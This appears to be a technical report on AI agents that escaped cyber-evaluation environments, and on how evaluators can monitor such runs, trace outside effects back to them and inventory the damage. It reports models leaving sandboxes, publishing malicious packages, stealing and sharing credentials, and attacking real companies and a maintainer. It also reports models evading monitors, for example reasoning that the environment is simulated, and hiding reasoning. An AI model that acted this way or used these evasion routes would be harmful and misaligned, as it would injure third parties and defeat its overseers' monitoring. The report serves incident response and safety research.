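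That rate may not hold for the next model. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that Anthropic designed to provoke such behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. By contrast, AISI reports in a research listing that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

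Live monitoring is even more demanding, because the monitor judges every action, not just the whole run. In a run of 1,000 actions, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of actions will interrupt almost every run. To interrupt only 1% of harmless runs of that length, it can wrongly flag at most about one action in 100,000.

Checking the alarms with a second monitor helps a great deal if the two make unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates as the first, the second would cut the 1,410 false alarms to about 14 and still keep nearly all of the real alarms. But two monitors that read the same transcript will often be wrong about the same runs, so the second is more useful if it uses other evidence, such as the egress log.

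### What makes cyber tests especially hard

Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. They often came after hundreds of turns (steps in which the model writes something or calls a tool) spent on legitimate attacks that ordinary security tools also flag. Irregular argues that a usable monitor has to account for how each test is designed. It adds that most security systems protect an organisation from threats to itself, and that few tools protect third parties from an agent working inside it.

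Anthropic's cyber classifiers stop customers from using Claude for attacks, and a single flagged turn is enough to end a session. When Anthropic ran them on the transcripts of its first three incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When applied only to the models' actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the models reached the public internet. The classifiers would have prevented all three incidents, but presumably also almost every legitimate cyber test, so Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests.

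Timing within a run also matters, and it differed a lot between incidents. Mythos 5 reached the real internet around its 30th action but didn't publish the harmful package until around its 1,400th, so an alarm for unexpected internet access would have given people plenty of time to step in. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target, then found the real company and downloaded the email addresses of all its users within about 45 more. These runs took between 10 and 34 hours for roughly 2,000 actions, so those 45 actions probably took less than an hour. A reviewer would have found nothing by reading only the first half of the transcript, and would have been too late to stop the download by checking alarms each evening.

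For the same reason, an alarm should stop the run, not just warn the agent. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns separated them.

### How much hand sampling can show

An evaluator who distrusts automated monitors might read a random sample of transcripts instead. If one run in 1,000 had outside effects, a sample of 3,000 transcripts would still have about a 5% chance of including none of those runs (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). An evaluator who reads 3,000 transcripts and finds no outside effects can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Across 141,006 runs, that allows for up to about 141 cases.

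With six cases among those runs, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have had only a 12% chance of including at least one. A reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Irregular fairly describes manual review as insufficient but still necessary.

Reading by hand works much better when straying is common. At AISI, 30 runs chosen at random from the 122 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten that strayed. So it would make sense to run a new test 30 times and read those transcripts in full before starting the rest. This wouldn't rule out a rare problem, but it would quickly expose a test that pushes agents outside, as AISI's faulty prompt sometimes did.

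People also notice things that nobody told a monitor to look for. After the random sample, they can review the runs most likely to contain trouble, such as very long ones and those in which the agent failed or tried to quit. These runs can't be used to estimate how common straying is, so the evaluator should count them separately. AISI's open-source tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

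### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

AI models are now commonly used to monitor other models by reading their actions, their written reasoning or both. Anthropic tested two such monitors on its first three incidents. The first was an offline monitor, which examines stored transcripts using Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second filter. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness. The second was the auto mode classifier from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. In auto mode, the classifier approves or denies each action before it happens.

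| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Offline, without reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Flagged nothing |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |

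The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most. The model kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Reading a model's reasoning can also help a monitor detect harm. The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm it had done. Without the reasoning, the monitor didn't flag the incident, perhaps because the tool calls and results alone didn't make it clear that anyone had been harmed.

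An evaluator can run the monitor both ways and investigate an alarm from either version. Based on Anthropic's evidence, this would have caught all three incidents. If each version wrongly flagged 1% of runs, using both could double the false alarms, to about 2,800 across the first review.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests a simpler check. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, without the earlier conversation. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions included a clear statement to that effect. A fresh copy may be better at recognizing a real server because it has no earlier decisions to justify. An evaluator would first need to measure how often it mistakes a well-made simulation for a real system, because good cyber ranges are designed to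 look convincing.

Pausing the agent to question it is less dependable. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on the plan to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was close to zero.

Auto mode did badly with the internal research model, possibly because its instructions tell it not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. A monitor needs this kind of exemption to be usable in a cyber test, but the exemption can also cover an agent that has left the test and still acts as if it were inside. Auto mode also lets the agent continue after a denial. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions again, while Opus 4.7 generally left the real target alone.

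Anthropic has since built live monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That is encouraging, but the designers already knew about the incidents when they built the monitors. A harder test would use incidents the designers hadn't seen and count how many ordinary runs the monitors stop.

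The checking need not take too much time. Suppose a round has 5,000 runs and each of the two versions of the offline monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. That gives at most 100 false alarms, which would take about 17 hours to check at ten minutes each. Reading 30 early transcripts at half an hour each adds 15 hours. Four people could do all of this in a day, which would fit even into the two or three days that Irregular usually has. The ten-minute estimate assumes that each alarm points to a particular action, because nobody can read a whole 30-hour run in that time.

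### Evidence from late 2026

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

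Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. According to a Chinese news summary of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models AISI tested could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they find it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That difficulty is somewhat reassuring for agent evaluations, where runs are long, but AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

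AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex steps, which suggests that a strong sandbox also makes escapes easier to detect.

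OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that later reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI considers both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but together they lead it to expect that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable.

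Ritika Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that developers moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. She adds that developers can't contain behavior they can't see. This gap is most worrying in tests that let agents use outside services, because the evaluator has to judge what an agent means by a message or a code change. A forbidden connection is easier to detect because the gateway records it regardless of what the model writes.

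## Linking an outside effect to the run that caused it

When an alarm inside a test points to a run, investigators look for what that run touched. An outsider who notices an effect first has to trace it back to a source that may be several companies away. Attribution covers five questions, and answering one doesn't settle the others.

| Question | What usually answers it | In the Hugging Face intrusion |
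|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Addresses in the victim's logs | A container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| Which run? | The egress log, transcripts, and keys issued to one run | Hundreds of runs that shared what they found |
| Which model? | The evaluator's list of runs | Mostly an unreleased OpenAI research model, but also GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Which operator? | Records from both sides | OpenAI |
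| Who is answerable? | Decisions, contracts and the law | OpenAI set up and ran the test; the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in it |

Investigators can easily stop before they identify the run that caused the effect. The agents attacked Hugging Face from a Modal customer's machine, but that customer was also a victim. Identifying OpenAI as the operator wasn't enough either, because OpenAI couldn't decide which models to shut down until it knew which ones had taken part. Legal liability aside, who is answerable depends on who chose the settings and approved the run, and a log of network traffic shows neither.

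### What Hugging Face could see

The AI agents behind the intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July came from a developer's own test. At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, and the software directing them seemed to be built on a tool for security research. But the company didn't know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

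Hugging Face published its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. Its summary, in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, the highest being 7,677 actions on 11 July, or 44% of all actions. By OpenAI's account, that was the day the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

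Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have shown the 3,779 actions of 9 July, when the agents were still setting up their base on the Modal customer's machine. While trying to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine. It matched the commands in those logs with records from its own processing servers and the interface that outside programs use. Much of the material was encrypted, and Hugging Face decoded most of it using open-weight models. This gave it a record of both what the agents sent and what arrived. Few victims will be able to do this, because they would need to find the intruder's logs on a machine they can reach.

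Even so, the reconstruction was better at establishing what the agents did than why they did it. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but agents trying to find out how the automated scorer worked could have gone to the same files. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning about the scorer was their main aim.

### What OpenAI could see

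OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies realised three days later that they were investigating the same event.

OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July about unusual activity involving Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages to its agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity behind the alert targeted OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But it led investigators to a file that agents had stored publicly with another company, which the report calls Organization 1, and from there to an account that agents had used to store data and tools.

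On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Three things now matched:

- The two credentials were in the agents' files and on Hugging Face's list of stolen ones.
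- The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- Both companies had independently come across the same account at Organization 1.

It is very unlikely that all three matches were coincidences, though any one of them could have been. Stolen credentials can pass through several hands, an intruder can write any server name into a file, and the login for the Organization 1 account had leaked publicly, so a stranger could have used it. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day and announced that the two companies were investigating together.

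Hugging Face and OpenAI might have made the link on 17 July if Hugging Face had sent the server and account names in its evidence and OpenAI had searched its own logs for them. A company that runs agents should routinely do this search when it hears of an attack by unknown agents, whether or not it is worried about its own data.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the activity. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board on Artifactory and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and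 revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Incident response leaders did not yet see how important the message board was. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) observes that testing resumed before anyone had combined the warnings into one account. The June episode seems the worst of these misses, because the evaluation continued even though the responders had correctly identified the source. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

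The investigation also found activity that was apparently unrelated to the July intrusion. On 26 May, agents in a separate research project had used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence of a connection between the two incidents. Both involved the same operator and affected platform, so an investigator who matched only on those two details would have treated them as one incident.

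### Finding the runs and the other victims

Identifying the individual runs was harder than identifying OpenAI. Until early July, many research jobs shared one Artifactory credential, so an entry under it could have come from any of them. The agents' messages helped somewhat, because agents signed them with names they had chosen. But METR at first mistook "PHASEONE" for a project phase, and learned only on a later visit that it was part of an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had both used it.

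OpenAI could still trace many actions to a specific model. The unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, including the main break-in. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a different Hugging Face production server, and another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Knowing which model acted affects what a developer does next, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also a commercial product, though customers used it with safeguards that the test had removed.

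Hugging Face and OpenAI found the other victims because they lay on the path between the two companies. Hugging Face traced the intrusion back to the Modal customer's machine. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the customer's involvement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 28 July and said that Modal's own platform was not compromised. In a statement to Reuters that Willison quotes, he said the customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code. OpenAI worked outwards from its own systems and reached the account at Organization 1. Tracing from both ends can miss a service that an agent tried and then abandoned, because it wouldn't lie on the path.

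### One line in a library's log and 40 runs

In an invented example, a public library finds that someone tried the account name "reader-4c9e" on its staff login page at 14:07:31 UTC. The login failed, but repeated attempts locked the staff out for an hour. The traffic came from the gateway of an evaluator that was testing 40 agents on questions they could answer by browsing the web. The evaluator had not added codes identifying each run to the traffic, so it has to use its records to match the library's report to a run.

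The evaluator first compares times. Of the 40 runs, 17 were carrying out a command within 30 seconds of the library's entry. The egress log shows that two of these, runs 8 and 31, connected to the library's server in that period. Finally, the evaluator looks up the account name, "reader-4c9e". Each run had its own account on a mock library catalogue, and this one belonged to run 27, which isn't one of the two.

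The library's clock turns out to be four minutes fast, so the attempt really happened at 14:03:31.

| Runs that remain | If the library's clock is right | After correcting it by four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Active that afternoon | 40 | 40 |
| Carrying out a command within 30 seconds | 17 | 15 |
| Connected to the library in that period | 2 (runs 8 and 31) | 2 (runs 12 and 27) |
| Issued the account name "reader-4c9e" | 0 | 1 (run 27) |

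Without the account name, the evaluator would have wrongly suspected runs 8 and 31, which had only looked up the library's opening hours. Their visits are still useful for comparing the gateway's clock with the library's, because each visit appears in both logs. If the gateway recorded run 8's request at 14:07:29 and the library recorded it at 14:11:29, the library's clock was 240 seconds ahead. Run 31's visit should show the same difference.

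The evaluator could instead search five minutes either side of the reported time. This would include the right run despite the clock error, but all four runs that had visited the library would remain candidates. A wide search works better for an obscure website than for a popular one. If one run in 20 contacts a service in any given minute, two of the 40 will match by chance, and all 40 might contact a package registry.

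The account name shows which run received the account, but another agent could have found the name and used it. The evaluator therefore checks run 27's transcript for the login command and the egress log for a connection at 14:03:31. Run 12 had connected 26 seconds earlier but fetched only one public page. Because the account name, the transcript and the corrected time agree, the evaluator can tell the library with some confidence that run 27 was responsible.

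### When several runs produce one effect

In AISI's test, agents used what other agents had left. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that agents in other runs could use them, and later left written instructions for working together.

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used the GitHub token left by another developer's agent to check whether a system inside the cyber range was contacting GitHub or a similar service. The other developer was presumably Anthropic, since Mythos 5 was the only other model that strayed. GitHub's records would tie the token to the account that created it, so an investigator relying on them could easily blame the wrong model. AISI avoided this mistake because it had the transcripts of both runs.

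The owner of an affected system may have even less evidence. At the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs, the model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. If the company finds that a record was deleted, any of the four runs or an agent from elsewhere could have deleted it. Anthropic's transcripts can show which of its own runs sent a deletion command, but they can't rule out that another organisation's agent deleted the record.

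When several runs contribute to one outside effect, investigators can record the chain of runs that led to it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent found 14 exposed user credentials and posted them on the message board on 10 July. Agents in other runs later posted more credentials from Hugging Face's production systems, and other agents used them. A useful record would name the run that took the final action, the runs that supplied what it used, and the evidence for each link. Counting only the final action would leave out the agent that shared the credentials, and counting every contributor separately would make one intrusion look like several.

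Such chains can also cross from one model to another. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased OpenAI model found material from the earlier activity in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. To explain that access, investigators had to examine runs that had ended days earlier.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Knowing which run caused an effect doesn't explain why the run behaved as it did. To find out why, investigators usually start with the but-for test, in which they try to determine whether the effect would still have happened if one factor had been different and everything else the same.

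For the harmful package on PyPI, the open internet connection clearly passes the test, because the agent couldn't have uploaded anything without it. The choice of model probably passes too. Anthropic replayed the transcript with different models from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the plan. Mythos 5 held back on its next turn in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Claude Opus 5. The prompt also mattered, since a reminder of the task's scope often stopped the model if it came right before the next action.

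In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that its models' biased reasoning and recklessness were also serious failures, but it still believed proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. These positions are compatible because an effect can depend on both the environment and the model.

AISI attributes its incident partly to the agent's persistence and partly to its own set-up, including the faulty prompt and the open internet access. Some agents strayed with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt wasn't necessary for all the straying, though it might have been in other runs. The same test of necessity applies to whatever prevented harm. *Deviant Machines* (2026) says a maintainer helped prevent harm by refusing the agent's code, as did a member of the public by opening it in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges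 that the outcome depended on such vigilance in several cases.

Necessary causes can't be assigned shares of the blame, such as 50% for the model, 20% for the prompt and 30% for the firm that built the environment. AISI later tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling its incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would therefore have prevented more than 99% of these deliveries. In a real test, closing the internet connection would have prevented 100% of them from reaching anyone. These figures add up to almost 200% because either change would have been enough by itself.

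For each factor, investigators can report what change would have prevented the effect, who could have made it, and whether they had reason to. For the PyPI package, Irregular controlled the connection, but Anthropic could have checked it. Only Anthropic had trained the model. This gives readers more to judge by than a percentage of responsibility would, and it allows two organisations to be fully responsible for the same event.

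The but-for test also fails when there are too many causes. METR counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. If any one of them had not taken part, the others would probably have succeeded anyway, since agents in separate runs had reproduced the same access. If the test were applied to one agent at a time, almost none of the 700 would count as a cause. Legal theorists instead ask whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. An agent that broke in using a shared credential can meet this standard even if another agent would have done the same an hour later. The but-for test still works for the operator, because there would have been no intrusion if OpenAI had kept its cyber tests closed after 5 July.

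### Re-running the model with different evidence

Evaluators can't repeat a real incident with one factor changed, but they can use resampling to test whether that factor affects the model's behavior. Researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, change the evidence the model sees, and let it continue from there many times. A second model simulates the results of the first model's commands, so nothing reaches the real internet. Researchers then compare how often the model takes the harmful action with and without the change.

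Anthropic did this with its first three incidents:

| Model and point in the run | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the package | Nothing | Continued in about 45% of replays |
| | Added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificates | Continued in about 45% |
| | Stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never continued by the original route; looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
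| Opus 4.7, after finding the real company | Nothing | Acted on the company's site in about 69% |
| | Added a registration record for a long-established business | About 67% |
| | Added a banner stating that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model, where it originally stopped | Nothing | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
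| | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | Never stopped |
| | Began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real | Always stopped |

The results suggest that the models had different problems. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made little difference, but signs that it lacked permission did make a difference. With added signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted on this only when the evidence was unambiguous.

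*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on AISI's incident. Just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, a summary had replaced the earlier text. The researchers edited this summary to add information that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, when asked directly, the model usually answered correctly that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

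Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often carried on in situations where they said, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. This makes it harder to explain the incident as a peculiarity of Mythos 5, although Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than the others for thinking that the maintainer was simulated.

### A tendency is not the cause of a particular harm

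These rates can mislead. In the real run, the internal research model recognised a company's name and stopped its attack, but in replays from the same point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Anyone who knew only the replays would have predicted that the attack continued. Harmful outcomes can be just as rare in replays, so a model that deletes a customer's records in only one replay out of 50 may still have deleted them in the real run.

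The rates aren't enough to fully answer the but-for question either. Without the banner that Anthropic showed to Opus 4.7, about 69 replays in 100 went ahead, and with it about 23 did. The real run had no banner and went ahead. From these rates, the chance that the banner would have prevented the real attack is between 67% and 100%. It is 67% if every run that would ignore the banner would also have gone ahead without one, because the banner then stops 46 of the 69. It is 100% if the 23 are all runs that would have held back without the banner, because the banner then stops all 69.

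The registration record changed the overall rate only from 69% to 67%, but it could still have made the difference in a single run. By the same calculation, the chance that it would have stopped the particular run that went ahead could be anywhere from about 3% to 48%. The range is this wide because the record might have discouraged some runs and encouraged others, with little effect on the average.

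These ranges also assume that the replays reproduce the original situation, which they do only partly. A replay starts partway through a run, so the model may continue what it was already doing, and the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if the prompt had been different from the start. The model may also notice that the tool results are imitations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays for this reason. In their separate set of 100 scenarios, it stated in 89% of attempts that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models often suspected in those scenarios that their alignment was being tested, which may partly explain their low attack rates.

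The main limitation of a replay is that it covers only the model's side of the event. The harm from the PyPI package also depended on 15 outside systems downloading it and on a security company's scanner leaking the company's credentials. The replay's simulated tool results can't show how likely either of those was. To establish that the package led to the break-in at that company, investigators need the upload command in the transcript, PyPI's record of the package, and the company's log of someone using the leaked credentials. Replays can help Anthropic decide what to change in the next model, but the security company is entitled to an explanation and a repair whatever the replays show.

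## Finding and repairing the damage

Once investigators know which run published a harmful package, they have to find out whom the package harmed, what the agent took or changed, and what it left behind that still works. NIST and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have proposed writing recommendations for incidents in which AI malfunctions. Until those appear, evaluators have to adapt general incident-response practice.

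### Listing what the agent affected

An effects inventory lists everything the agent did beyond the evaluation boundary and everyone it reached. Investigators can build one in four steps:

1. Copy every outside address, account and message from the egress log, the transcript and the list of credentials, including failed attempts.
2. For each entry, work out what the agent read, changed or left there.
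3. Follow the result one step further, to the machine that installed the file, the person who read the message or the system that accepts the stolen password. Add whatever turns up to the list and repeat the second step for it.
4. Grade the effect on each party.

A trail is complete when a step leads to nobody new. Often investigators have to stop earlier because only an outsider has the records for the next step. They should keep the entry for that trail open until the outsider answers.

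Three of the grades come from computer security. Confidentiality covers data the agent saw or copied, integrity covers anything it altered or deleted, and availability covers services that stopped working. These three don't cover most of what happened to the maintainer in AISI's case, so the inventory also needs grades for money, time and distress. Each is marked none, minor, serious or unknown. Investigators should write "unknown" wherever they haven't looked, because readers will take a blank to mean nothing happened.

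### The package that reached a company nobody had chosen

Claude Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI to get the fictional company in its exercise to install it. The inventory below applies the four steps to Anthropic's July and September accounts of the incident.

| Entry in the records | One step further | Gravest known effect | Still to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with a free email provider | The provider | Minor: an account opened for a harmful purpose | Whether the account still works |
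| Attempts to pay for a phone number | Payment services, and the owners of any credentials the agent tried | None known: the attempts failed | Whose credentials they were |
| PyPI account and three versions of the package | PyPI and its users | Serious: harmful software in a public registry for about an hour | Whether copies remain elsewhere |
| Signs that machines had installed the package | The owners of 15 systems | Serious: the agent's code ran on their machines | What each machine sent back |
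| The place where the package delivered what it collected | A security company | Serious: the agent obtained working credentials | Whether anyone else could read them there |
| Connections made with those credentials | The company's live database, and anyone whose data it holds | Serious: the agent got into the database | What it read or changed |

The security company appears only in the fifth row. The package reached the company because its scanner routinely installs new Python packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

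No scope statement could have named this company, because the scope is written before the run and the affected parties were those whose software happened to fetch a new package automatically during one particular hour. A scope can, however, prohibit a kind of action, such as publishing anything at all.

By September Anthropic believed that all 15 machines belonged to security vendors, which had installed the package in isolated environments to study it. That is much less worrying than if they had been ordinary developers' laptops. But the machine that leaked its credentials was also a scanner, so the other owners still have to check what their scanners could reach.

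The figure of 15 may also be too low. If investigators count the machines that contacted the agent, they will miss any that ran the package but blocked its outgoing traffic. PyPI's download records could help fill this gap. Many companies also keep copies of public packages on their own servers, as OpenAI did with Artifactory, and deleting a package from PyPI doesn't delete those copies.

### How damage estimates change

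Anthropic's estimate for the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs moved in the opposite direction.

| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Credentials, and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data | Bulk download of user data, including every user's email address; secrets and chat histories |
| Changes | None mentioned | Modified records and a deleted user account |
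| Service | No interruption mentioned | The backend, the part of the service that handles its data, stopped responding |

The July account's "several hundred rows" fits the 433 users the model counted, and Anthropic already called this the most serious impact it had found. But anyone grading the damage from that account would have recorded only a serious loss of confidentiality. The September account adds a loss of integrity and possibly of availability.

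Anthropic published the first account six days after identifying the incidents. For the second, it focused on one of the four runs, the one with the most aggressive actions, so less may have happened in the other three.

The difference matters to the company because each kind of damage needs a different repair. The company can replace leaked credentials, but it can restore a deleted account only from a backup made before the deletion. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic sent its first notices on 27 July. If the deletion happened in April and the company keeps backups for 30 days, the last backup containing the account would have expired before Anthropic notified the company.

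The backend's failure is harder to grade. The agent's activity may have overloaded or broken it, but the company could also have taken it down for unrelated reasons. Only the company's logs are likely to show which happened, so "unknown" is the right grade for availability until someone has read them.

An evaluator that has to give an early estimate can date it and list what nobody has examined yet. In July, the company would have known to save its backups at once if the estimate had included a line such as "changes to the company's data: not yet checked".

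### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

In its public account, AISI reports only that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". The technical report, which Willison quotes, goes a little further and concludes from them that "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted". iTnews ran the subheading "No damage done", without either qualification.

How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on how likely it was to find any harm that occurred. Suppose investigators initially see a 20% chance that a run harmed somebody. If their search would uncover nine harms in ten and it finds none, the chance drops to about 2%. If it would uncover only three in ten, the chance is still about 15%. Investigators could truthfully write "we found no evidence of harm" in both cases.

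Evidence that a harm did not occur has to come from a record that would look different if it had. For example, the project's GitHub history can show that nobody merged the agent's code. To learn whether the agent's emails and files harmed the people who received them, AISI would need to hear from those people or from the owners of their machines.

A member of the public tested the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, which a reader of "no harm" might not expect. AISI acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The two maintainers also received emails from invented people and had to deal with a hostile contribution. Whether that counts as harm depends on the definition, but an inventory with grades for time and distress would record it either way.

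OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has stronger support for some findings than for others. Agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory with one of their own, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other internal job had fetched or run it. This finding is fairly strong because OpenAI runs both the server and the jobs that might have used the image. The report uses similar wording about Organization 1, the company where agents stored data and tools, but that finding is weaker because the records that could settle it belong to someone else.

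After a leak of older access keys, RubyGems (2026), the public registry for Ruby software, said that packages already published had never been at risk, because nobody can rewrite an existing release. It couldn't be as sure that nobody had used a leaked key to publish something new. Rather than rely on its logs to rule this out, RubyGems cancelled every key of that type and asked owners to check their packages. When a credential is easy to replace, it makes sense to replace it without waiting for proof of misuse.

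### Estimating how many parties nobody has found

Investigators can sometimes estimate how many affected parties are missing from the inventory. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose an evaluator's logs name 12 affected parties. Eight parties have reported something by themselves, and six of these are also in the logs. Together, the two lists contain 14 different parties. Since the logs include six of the eight that reported, they seem to catch about 75% of affected parties. If 12 is 75% of the total, the total is 16:

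`12 × 8 / 6 = 16`

So two parties have probably not been found. This estimate is rough because the lists are short. If the evaluator fails to notice that an address in its log and a company in its inbox are the same party, the overlap falls from six to five and the estimated total rises to about 19.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a party's chance of being on the other. This will often be false for agent incidents, because effects that victims don't notice also tend to be hard to find in the logs. Copying a file from an open server might take one ordinary request, while breaking a website can take thousands.

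| | Affected parties | In the logs | Reported by outsiders | On both lists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conspicuous effects | 12 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Quiet effects | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **All effects** | **24** | **12** | **8** | **6** |

The evaluator sees only the last three figures in the bottom row and again calculates 16, but the true number is 24. Only parties with conspicuous effects sent reports, so the reports show how well the logs catch conspicuous effects, and the evaluator wrongly applies the same 75% to quiet ones. If the logs had caught quiet effects equally well, the estimate would have been right even though none of those victims reported anything.

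A similar error occurs when one list influences the other. If the evaluator writes to the parties in its logs and two of them then report a problem, their reports increase the overlap but add no new information. Without those two reports, the estimate is 12 × 6 / 4 = 18. Evaluators should therefore count only reports that arrived before they wrote to anyone, and record why they searched the logs for each party.

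The method would have given no answer for Anthropic's first three incidents. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so the list of victims' reports was empty and the formula would have divided by zero.

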